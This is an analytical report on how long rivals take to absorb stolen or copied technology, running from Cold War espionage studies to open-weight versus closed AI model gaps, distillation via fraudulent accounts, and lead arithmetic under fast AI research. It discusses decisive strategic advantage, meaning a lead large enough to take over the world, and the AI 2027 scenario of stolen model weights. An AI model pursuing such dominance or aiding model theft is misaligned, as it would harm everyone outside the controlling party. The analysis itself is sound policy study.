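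| What the lag measures | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of a project | A firm decides to develop a product | Its rivals know | 12–18 months |
| Imitation of a product | The imitator begins its research | The imitator's version goes on sale | 70% of the time the original took |
| Use of another firm's technology | The first firm's work appears | Another firm cites it | 4.8 years |
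| Adoption by a country | Someone invents the technology | The country starts to use it | 45 years |
| The gap in AI | A leading model reaches a score | A freely downloadable model matches it | 2–6 months |

### How soon rivals find out

An imitator first has to learn about a new product or process. For a 1985 paper, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets reached competitors. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how one worked generally leaked within about a year. Since many industrial projects take several years, rivals must often have known about a project before it was finished.

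Know-how can leak through engineers who help each other. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) explains that engineers often need information so specialised that nobody has published it. Working it out themselves is slow and expensive, so they ask other specialists, and those most likely to know often work for competing firms. Von Hippel found that engineers at rival American steel mills regularly traded know-how in this way.

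Firms hear about a technology much sooner than they can build on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to estimate how long ideas took to spread through the American economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags include the time the second firm spent doing and publishing its own research, so they overstate how long it took to understand the first firm's work.

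### Seventy per cent as long as the original

The best estimate of how long copying itself takes comes from a 1981 study by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. Competitors had already imitated 34 of these, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated what imitation would involve. The study covered every stage from applied research to the start of sales, including building a factory.

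Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average and took about 70% as long. For about half of the products, though, the imitator took either less than 40% or more than 100% as long as the innovator.

About one in seven products cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, even though the imitations were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator had a technological edge, often because making related products had given it know-how that wasn't in its patents and that rivals could not easily get, at least for a while. Outside the case histories, this is probably the best evidence that unwritten knowledge slows imitators down. It also suggests that for most products, the missing know-how did not outweigh the advantage of going second.

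Some of the copying cases described earlier fall within this range. The time ratio was about 0.85 for Meta's copy of GPT-3 and 1.4 for ChangXin's version of Samsung's process, even though prosecutors say ChangXin had the recipe.

Patents did little to slow imitators. Firms estimated that a patent had raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11% overall and about 30% for prescription drugs. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose secret information.

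Mansfield's ratios measure how long competent firms in the same industry took to copy products legally, usually with the product in front of them, so they don't show how much faster those firms would have been with stolen files. The products are also more than 40 years old and mostly physical, which makes the 70% figure a poor basis for predicting how long an AI developer would take.

### What Stasi spying did for East Germany

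Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found much longer lags in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology, on average, 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

This figure measures how long countries take to adopt a technology, not how long they take to copy it. A country can buy a tractor without knowing how to make one, and it may wait decades to buy one because its farmers are poor or labour is cheap. The figure is still a reason not to assume that everyone who could use a technology does so as soon as it is available.

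In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson came closer to measuring the effect of theft. They used records of the information that East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, received from its informants between 1970 and 1989. They compared how much information each industry got with how its total factor productivity (output after allowing for the labour and capital used) changed relative to the same industry in West Germany.

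East German industries that received more stolen information narrowed their productivity gap with the West. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points wider. But East Germany was still far behind after 20 years of large-scale spying.

A small number of high-quality reports accounted for most of the benefit, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most. East German computer engineers, who produced the best copy of the IBM System/360, fit this pattern. The pattern suggests that a follower needs considerable knowledge of its own to use someone else's. If the same holds in AI, the rivals best able to use a stolen recipe are the ones nearest to the leader, which would also have caught up soonest without it.

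The study measures productivity across whole industries, so it doesn't show how long anyone took to use a particular stolen document. Productivity also depends on management, investment and access to materials. East German engineers could have understood a process and still lacked the equipment to run it.

### The argument that weapons have become harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that advanced weapons are harder to imitate now than a century ago, even with stolen plans. Many scholars of international relations had assumed the opposite, reasoning that latecomers can use the leaders' research for free and that global trade and hacking have made this easier.

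The Gillis' explanation is complexity. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Tupolev's team had catalogued about 105,000 parts in a bomber in 1945, so such counts vary with what qualifies as a component, but the argument doesn't depend on exact numbers. When more parts have to work together near their physical limits, a small mistake in one can spoil the performance of the whole aircraft. The know-how for preventing such mistakes is spread across large organisations with long experience, so a spy can't collect it in one place.

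Andrea and Mauro Gilli compared Germany's effort to match British battleships with China's effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany commissioned its first modern battleship in 1909, only three years after Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* had made earlier designs obsolete. That supports the commenter in the 2019 thread who thought a better battleship had given no lasting advantage. China struggled to match the F-22, although hackers had stolen large amounts of data on American military aircraft. The Chinese J-20 entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and the Gillis argued that it still had inferior engines and was easier to detect.

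Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the argument in a published exchange with the Gillis later that year. One problem with the argument is that stealth fighters are among the hardest weapons to make, while drones and guided missiles have spread to many countries. A rival may not need an equally good aircraft if it can build missiles that shoot the original down. China has also kept improving the J-20 and now has more of them than the 187 F-22s the United States put into service. So the evidence is stronger for a long delay than for a lasting inability to copy.

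Complexity is less of an obstacle to someone with stolen software, because the software is already complete and needs no manufacturing. The Gillis' argument applies better to training a large model, where thousands of chips, the network connecting them, the data and the software all have to work together for months. A thief who copies the code doesn't get the rest of that system or the people who keep it running.

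### How far behind the followers in AI are

Most measurements of the gap between AI developers compare *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or its partners. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

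On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model on this index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The exact lag depends on the date used to measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

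The gap depends more on the type of test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cybersecurity at about twice Raschka's general figure. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. The leading closed models had reached 171, although some of the scores came from only a few tests.

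In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has broadly held since.

Followers also look better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In another test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

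There is no clear trend in the general gap. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025 and at four months for early 2026. The three leading American developers are closer to each other. In October 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied at 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's best model scored 166. Google's previous release, a smaller model from early September, had scored 157. In November, Anthropic moved ahead with 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

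### Why the gap is not an absorption time

None of these followers is known to have started with the leader's code or weights on the day from which the gap is measured. Moonshot was developing its next model long before Claude Fable 5.1 came out, and DeepSeek was working on reasoning models before OpenAI announced o1. A gap of three months can therefore separate two projects that each took a year or more.

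The gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. This is closer to a lead, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, but the two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same pace.

The gap is also measured from public releases, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They think competition has since forced companies to release models much sooner. Still, a thief inside a leading company could take an unreleased model, which would be further ahead of rivals' models than the published figures show.

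A rival only three months behind might catch up on its own before it could put a stolen training recipe to use. But nobody knows in advance how long either route will take. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, presents a mathematical model in which a rival can get a substitute for a withheld AI model by several routes, including its own research, theft and distillation. It uses whichever succeeds first. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding every month, the rates add together:

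average wait = 1 ÷ (rate by research + rate by theft)

Suppose research alone would take a rival 12 months on average, and stealing and absorbing the leader's work would also take 12. Each route succeeds at a rate of 1/12 per month, so a rival that tried both would wait six months on average for the first success. Theft can therefore help even when it is no faster than research. This assumes that the two efforts are independent and don't compete for the same engineers, which would rarely be true of a small company.

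Commey notes that when a route has several parts that a rival can work on at the same time, the rival has to wait for the slowest, as the Soviet bomb designers waited for plutonium. If the parts have to be done in order, their times add up. Commey's model has a separate term for the delay between getting released weights and using them effectively. The main version sets this delay to zero, and the model's other time figures are assumptions too. Nobody seems to have measured absorption times across enough AI developers to provide better figures.

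### How much of the difference is "secret sauce"

If followers trail mainly because they have less compute, a stolen recipe won't help them much. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and technique. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They estimated training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

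Their equation divides each result into four parts, leaving aside a constant:

log-odds of the score = compute + release period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. The release period accounts for progress that everyone shares. The developer's part, the "secret sauce", is anything that consistently lets one company get better results than others from the same compute. The remainder is specific to one model.

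Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. A company's methods also add to the log-odds, so Mertens and colleagues could express the effect of those methods in terms of compute. If a company's methods add 0.79, its models do as well as those of an ordinary developer with ten times the compute.

| Source of improvement or difference | Equivalent in compute |
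|---|---|
| Growth in the compute used for the top model | Nearly 5,000 times |
| Progress shared by all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 times |
| The most efficient developer compared with small developers | About 61 times |
| Efficient and inefficient models from one developer (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 times |

Among the best models, compute mattered most. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first part of the period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model in the last part. The increase in compute could explain the whole improvement between them. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models would have suggested. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without more compute than its rivals.

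Technique mattered much more for smaller models. The compute needed to reach a modest score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers and by a factor of almost 8,000 when small developers were included. Shared progress and companies' own techniques contributed about equally. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explained 14–18% in the broadest samples, and up to 34% when the researchers analyzed large and small models separately.

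A stolen recipe could still be valuable to some rivals. Compute explains so much at the top partly because it varied by a factor of thousands. Two companies with similar data centres have similar compute, so technique would account for most of the difference between their models. At the shared rate of progress, 7.5 times over about 20 months, a recipe that tripled a company's efficiency would be worth roughly 11 months of progress, while the measured gaps between developers are only a few months.

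Mertens and colleagues' "secret sauce" covers more than secrets, including good data, engineering skill and training on other models' output. Microsoft had the highest efficiency, at 60.5 times the level of small developers, but it trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, so some of its apparent skill may have come from a leading developer. DeepSeek, which is famous for efficiency, scored only 2.3 on the same scale. One benchmark gives a narrow view of a company's technique, and when the researchers repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, company-specific technique seemed to matter somewhat more.

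The large differences *within* companies make it harder to attribute efficiency to what a team knows. A company whose models differ in efficiency by a factor of 41 built them all with much the same staff and unwritten knowledge. Some of the variation is probably deliberate, because a company may design one model for general use and another for programming. But if experienced engineers often produce inefficient models, hiring a few of them won't guarantee that a rival gets an efficient model.

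The frontier results are also less certain than they look. The leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so the figures for models like GPT-4.5 are rough estimates. The formula counts only the compute used to process training text, so it leaves out failed experiments. The data also end before most reasoning models appeared.

### What a follower can learn from the leader's answers

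Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute could make up the difference in other ways. It judged each method by whether it would help the developer with less compute more than the leader, because a method that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged. Compute is unevenly divided between countries, at least, with 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

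On that test, inventing better methods doesn't look promising. Poorer developers may have to take risks on unusual ideas, but richer ones can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions, including the transformer, also bring larger savings to developers who train larger models.

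Copying the leaders' methods has a similar problem, since the leaders can copy too. They read the academic literature, study their rivals' open models and hire their staff. Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying could make up for anything like a tenfold shortage of compute.

*Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, is more promising because it mainly benefits whoever is behind. DeepSeek showed how well it can work by using R1's answers to train smaller versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives the models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and one science test, GPQA. The size listed for R1 counts only the weights it uses at any one time.

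| Model | Weights in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model with 7 billion weights kept nearly all of R1's ability on MATH but lost much of it on the harder AIME problems and the science questions. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA.

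A follower doesn't need an enormous number of answers to copy a model. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for American sanctions, cites Anthropic's February 2026 statement that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them.

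MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, and Moonshot on tools and reasoning in agents. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that its own model could learn from the grades. When Anthropic closed accounts, the companies' suppliers replaced them within hours. Just Security, in arguing for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability the companies gained, and says the benefit probably depends on how well a company can work the data into its own training.

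Distillation has limits. Distilled models tend to be better at the tested skills than at recalling facts, and a leader can keep its best model private. To train a strong reasoning model, a follower probably still has to let the model learn by trial and error, which takes compute and suitable problems. Epoch AI guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

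### Two and a half months of inside information

Buck and Anders tried to estimate how useful insider knowledge is. Buck, an AI safety researcher outside the big companies, imagined choosing between working at a leading AI company, and so learning what its employees know, and seeing now everything an outsider like Buck would know some months in the future. Buck's median guess was that the two would be equally useful if the look ahead were 2.5 months. Employees whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has done a proper survey.

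The figure applies to information that helps make AI go well, not information that helps copy a model. Buck thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave safely and what goes wrong when they do. Buck ranks details of algorithms and model design last, and doesn't consider the mixture of training data very important. A rival's engineers would probably rank them in the opposite order.

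Buck is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because researchers at AI companies sometimes volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets, much as von Hippel's steel engineers traded know-how. Someone without those contacts would gain more from becoming an insider. Employees don't know everything either, because companies restrict some information and an employee sees only one company's secrets. Buck guesses that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't.

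AI developers sometimes work out the same secret as their rivals. Buck and Anders report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked out the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them. A thief who stole that result from one of the three companies would have learned something the other two already knew.

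Buck doubts that the leading companies have much secret know-how, partly because open-weight models are not far behind. But Buck and Anders add that the developers of those models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their methods are further behind than their benchmark scores suggest. If so, a follower only three months behind on benchmarks could still learn much from the leader's training methods.

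## What stolen code is worth when research speeds up

At the present pace of research, a three-month lead gives an AI developer only modest protection. If AI systems did most of the research, three months could bring as much progress as years do now. A stolen system would then be badly out of date by the time a rival had spent those months learning to use it, unless AI sped up the learning too. Nobody has seen research run that fast, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and one detailed scenario.

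### A lead of 0.3 to 3 years

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's premise of an Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. Many people who shared this premise concluded that no AI project could get far ahead, because progress would be continuous and rivals would buy or steal each other's technology. Kokotajlo accepted the premise but still put the chance of a *decisive strategic advantage* at more than 30%. This is a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world, whether or not it tries.

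The argument relies on Kokotajlo's view that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. By the same reasoning, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive in the AI era. Kokotajlo considered a lead of about a year normal for a very well-funded technology project.

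The leader would also have to keep its secrets for a few years. Kokotajlo expected that when research sped up enormously, leaks and successful spying would increase only a little, because the people and institutions would be much the same as now. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy has far more ways to leak than one AI project. Kokotajlo added that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

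The Soviet case is weak support because the bomb's designers had to wait for plutonium. The 30-year figure is also doubtful. It comes from comparing large countries, and one critic pointed out that a much smaller organisation would need a longer lead. Another noted that the United States had a technological lead of about 30 years when it invaded Afghanistan, but the invasion was still a political defeat.

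### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In the original essay, he had confused how many ideas the leader has that the follower lacks with how long the follower needs to discover them.

Kokotajlo explains the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. At 10 metres per second they are about 30 metres apart, and at 30 metres per second they are about 90 metres apart. The distance, which stands for ideas, triples, but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI developers would be in this position if each made all its own discoveries and kept them secret.

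Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the distance between them grows only slightly as they speed up. If they are still about 30 metres apart when they reach 30 metres per second, the second car is one second behind.

Similarly, a developer with three years' worth of secret ideas would be only 0.3 years ahead once everyone's research ran ten times faster. To stay three years ahead, it would need 30 years' worth of secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. A company that did 30% of the important research by itself might still manage it.

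A shorter lead can be just as powerful if research speeds up. If a lead shrinks from three years to 0.3 years while research becomes ten times faster, it still represents three years of progress at the old pace. When a reader suggested that power depends on ideas more than on time, Kokotajlo said this might be right and called the model "a bit janky". A delay of fixed length can also become very harmful when everyone speeds up. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, estimates in its central scenario that adopting AI late would leave average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they could have been.

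Theft adds to the follower's speed by giving it ideas that only the leader had discovered. But those ideas don't help the follower until it has learned to use them.

### An illustration in months

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let L be the lead, A the absorption time, and T the time it takes to train a model once the follower understands the recipe. A follower that steals today's recipe reaches the leader's present level after A + T months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. So:

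gap after one theft = A + T, if that is less than L

Suppose the lead (L) is 7 months, absorbing the stolen code (A) takes 2, and training (T) takes 3, as Epoch AI assumed. The theft cuts the gap from 7 months to 5. If the lead was only 3 months, the theft gains the follower nothing. This calculation can understate the gain, because a follower can sometimes use a single stolen technique without absorbing the whole recipe.

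Now let research run m times faster than today and absorption k times faster. Absorption takes A ÷ k months, and in each of those months the leader makes m months of progress at the old pace:

leader's progress during absorption = A × m ÷ k

The 2019 commenters disagreed over whether k would keep up with m. The table shows how much this matters if A is 4 months and research runs ten times faster (m = 10), leaving training aside.

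| How much faster absorption becomes (k) | Time to absorb the stolen code | Leader's progress meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 days | 4 months |
| 5 times | 24 days | 8 months |
| 3.3 times | 36 days | 12 months |
| No faster | 4 months | 40 months |

Stolen code can help a follower even if absorption speeds up less than research does. Suppose the leader is ahead by 12 months of progress at the old pace, and the follower's research, like the leader's, now runs ten times faster. The follower would reach the leader's present level in 1.2 months without stealing anything. Theft helps if the follower can absorb the code in less time than that, which requires absorption to become more than 3.3 times faster. If absorption is no faster than today, the follower would catch up sooner through its own research.

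A follower whose research has not sped up is much worse off. It also starts 12 months behind, but after four months it would be 48 months behind without the theft and 40 months behind with it. That eight-month difference is not nearly enough to keep the follower competitive.

### Whose AI does the copying

The argument over k and m resumed in August 2025, when Tom Davidson asked in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all others economically. He thought the strongest objection was that followers could copy or steal the leader's technology. For example, OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, had made such systems much easier to reproduce. Davidson expected a country to need a large, coordinated effort to stop this kind of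 copying.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, arguing that leaks, spying and copying happen "at ordinary human pace". He said engineers who took apart a leader's new product would need about as long as they do now to work out how it was made, even if the leader was inventing things 100 times faster. Davidson replied that a copier starts with clues an inventor doesn't have, and asked why AI that makes invention 100 times faster should speed up copying any less.

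They soon found that Kokotajlo had assumed only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson had assumed both sides did. Kokotajlo then agreed that followers with equally good AI might copy almost 100 times faster. A follower whose AI was six months older would copy faster than people could but more slowly than the leader invented. Kokotajlo thought that even if copying took this follower only a month or two, the copy would probably be obsolete by the time it was ready.

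Davidson conceded that this was plausible if AI improved extremely fast. By Davidson's rough estimate, six months might then be worth as much as having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. But the leader's AI would eventually stop improving so quickly, and the follower's could catch up. The follower might also be able to rent the leader's AI and use it to do the copying, although the leader would have good reason to forbid this.

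Davidson and Kokotajlo were thinking mainly of physical products such as robots, which a follower has to take apart and manufacture. A follower with stolen code can skip both steps. The exchange also suggests a weakness in the 2019 worry about engineers' intuition. If engineers have to develop a feel for each new design before anyone can improve on it, that should slow the leader's research too. For the leader's research to run ten times faster while followers absorb stolen code no faster than they do now, either the leader must have much better AI, or AI must be far better at inventing things than at explaining other people's inventions.

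Even with equal AI, the leader keeps one advantage: its engineers learned their system gradually as they built it, while a thief's engineers have to learn all of it at once. That makes A large, but it doesn't make k small. The best open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, so a serious follower has nearly as much AI help as the leader. For work that AI can do, k is therefore probably not far below m at present.

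### Fewer chips and repeated thefts

A follower with fewer chips takes longer to train the same model. If L is 12 months, A is 2, and training would take the leader 3 months, the result depends heavily on the follower's compute.

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Time to train | Time to use the stolen recipe | Gap after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 months | 5 months | 5 months |
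| Half | 6 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 14 months | 12 months, no gain |
| A tenth | 30 months | 32 months | 12 months, no gain |

A follower with few chips would do better to apply the recipe to a smaller model, but it would not match the leader that way. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes such a situation, in which democracies have a substantial lead in compute but Chinese models are not far behind in ability. Anthropic supports the export controls that maintain this lead, so it has an interest in the argument. If the description is right, Chinese developers have worked around much of their chip shortage, and a stolen recipe would help them most where those workarounds fall short.

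If research sped up, training could become the main delay for a rival with stolen code. Suppose research runs ten times faster but a training run still takes 3 months. Even a rival that understood the stolen recipe immediately would fall behind by the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the old pace while it trained its model. The leader also has to train its models, and may not be able to advance ten times faster if every improvement needs a new run. It could avoid that limit by continually updating an existing model. A rival that had stolen the weights could do the same, but one with only the recipe would first have to train a model from scratch.

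A rival with continuing access could steal each new version, but it would still be at least A + T behind. If A is 2 months, T is 3 months, and the rival steals a new version every month, it will always be 5 to 6 months behind. The Soviet bloc had the same problem with its copies of IBM's computers.

Absorption should get faster with practice, since engineers who know last month's code only have to study the changes. If this cut A to half a month, the follower would be 3.5 to 4.5 months behind. But the follower would have to keep its own system close enough to the leader's for the changes to fit.

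### Secrets of a few lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that employees could relay many key AI secrets in a short conversation, and that these secrets would soon be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more compute. At the recent pace of improvement in algorithms, a gain of that size takes roughly two to four years.

Others agree that valuable secrets can be very small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that algorithmic insights are often "conceptually compact, broadly applicable, and easily transferable", and warn that stealing them could compress years of AI progress. They saw no strong link between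 an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defined protection against theft in terms of the most useful 10 kilobytes of what a leading developer has learned in the past month, which is around 1,700 words of plain text. The developer is protected if a thief can get no more than a tenth of this, or 1 kilobyte. Stealing a model's weights means moving about 2 terabytes, which is two billion times as much (Dean's text gives the ratio as a million). Dean also estimated that around 1,000 people at a leading company had fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

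Secrets are therefore likely to get out, but even one that is easy to steal can take a long time to use. A few stolen lines are enough only for a team that already has the rest of the system. The four techniques that ByteDance's researchers added to DeepSeek's published method would fit on a page, and a stolen copy of that page could have saved them most of two months. A team without their training software or experience would have gained much less from it.

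Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key implementation details of a breakthrough, while more people know the basic idea. A short conversation is much more likely to convey the idea than the details. In the speedrun experiments, pseudocode helped the agents much more than a prose description did.

Aschenbrenner compares AI companies to quantitative trading firms, whose employees said they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. But a competing trading firm already has the data, software and traders to act on what it hears. The comparison therefore works best for AI developers with similar capabilities, and the tacit-knowledge objection is also weakest for them. Such rivals may need only days to use a small secret, but they are also the most likely to discover it themselves.

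Faster research also shortens the useful life of a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone finds a better technique or independently discovers the same insight. A secret that would be useful for 20 months at today's pace might be useful for only two months if research ran ten times faster, in which case a rival that needed four months to absorb it would gain nothing.

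Stolen secrets could be worth the claimed 10 to 100 times as much compute only to a rival that has no equivalent techniques of its own. Even then, the leader would still be using the same techniques on more chips. A developer can also need more hardware than its reported training costs suggest. DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A stolen recipe could have saved it only part of that spending.

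Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they could protect their secrets. But the best Chinese models have stayed within months of them on general tests. The secrets may have leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared, or they may have been worth less than expected. Distillation and independent research could also explain the small gap, so it doesn't show how valuable theft is.

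### A stolen model that helps the thief

Aschenbrenner was most worried about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. A rival that was far behind could immediately use copies of it to build better AI, and the American lead would vanish. But he thought stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China.

A capable model could also help the thief absorb stolen code. In the earlier example, absorption takes four months without AI, and the leader's research runs ten times faster than before. If the thief needs one month to get the stolen model working well, and the model then does the remaining three months' work ten times faster, in about nine days, absorption takes 1.3 months in all. In that time the leader makes 13 months of progress at the old pace, instead of the 40 it would make in four months.

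If the model can speed up only half of the remaining work, absorption takes 2.65 months, and the leader meanwhile makes 26.5 months of progress. Even an infinitely fast model couldn't get this below 2.5 months, because people would still have to do the other half at their own speed. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes a theft like this. The leading American company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. With Agent-2's help, OpenBrain is improving its algorithms three times as fast as it could without AI.

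In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has about half as much compute as OpenBrain. It has several kinds of chips that don't work together easily, and its training software is slower and fails more often. According to a footnote, solving these problems is mostly "a matter of effort and testing", and the stolen model is good at both. Within a month or so, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

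No experiment supports that one-month figure, but AI agents are good at this kind of work. They can quickly check whether machines are running and how much of their capacity is in use. DeepCent's engineers also know their own equipment, so they don't have to learn everything that OpenBrain's engineers know.

By August the theft has helped DeepCent cut OpenBrain's lead from six months to two, but DeepCent is working at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. AI makes its algorithmic research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain. By Kokotajlo's correction from 2021, DeepCent has fallen further behind in algorithmic progress. When it was six months behind, OpenBrain's research was running at 1.5 to 3 times its normal pace, so DeepCent lacked 9 to 18 months of ordinary progress. A two-month gap at 10 to 25 times the normal pace represents 20 to 50 months.

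Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore accept much of the objection about infrastructure. In their scenario, Russian spies also routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gets little use from them because it has no major AI project of its own. They stress that their dates are uncertain and that progress during 2027 could be five times slower or faster. If it were five times slower, a thief would lose a fifth as much progress for each month spent learning to use the code.

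AI 2027 also leaves some room for tacit knowledge. In its scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but it is better than only about a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists at choosing which experiments to run. That skill is harder to train because the results of a choice take longer to appear. OpenBrain can rely on its best researchers to choose experiments, while DeepCent, which has stolen only the model, must rely on its own staff. This advantage lasts until September 2027, when OpenBrain develops a model that is better at AI research than any human.
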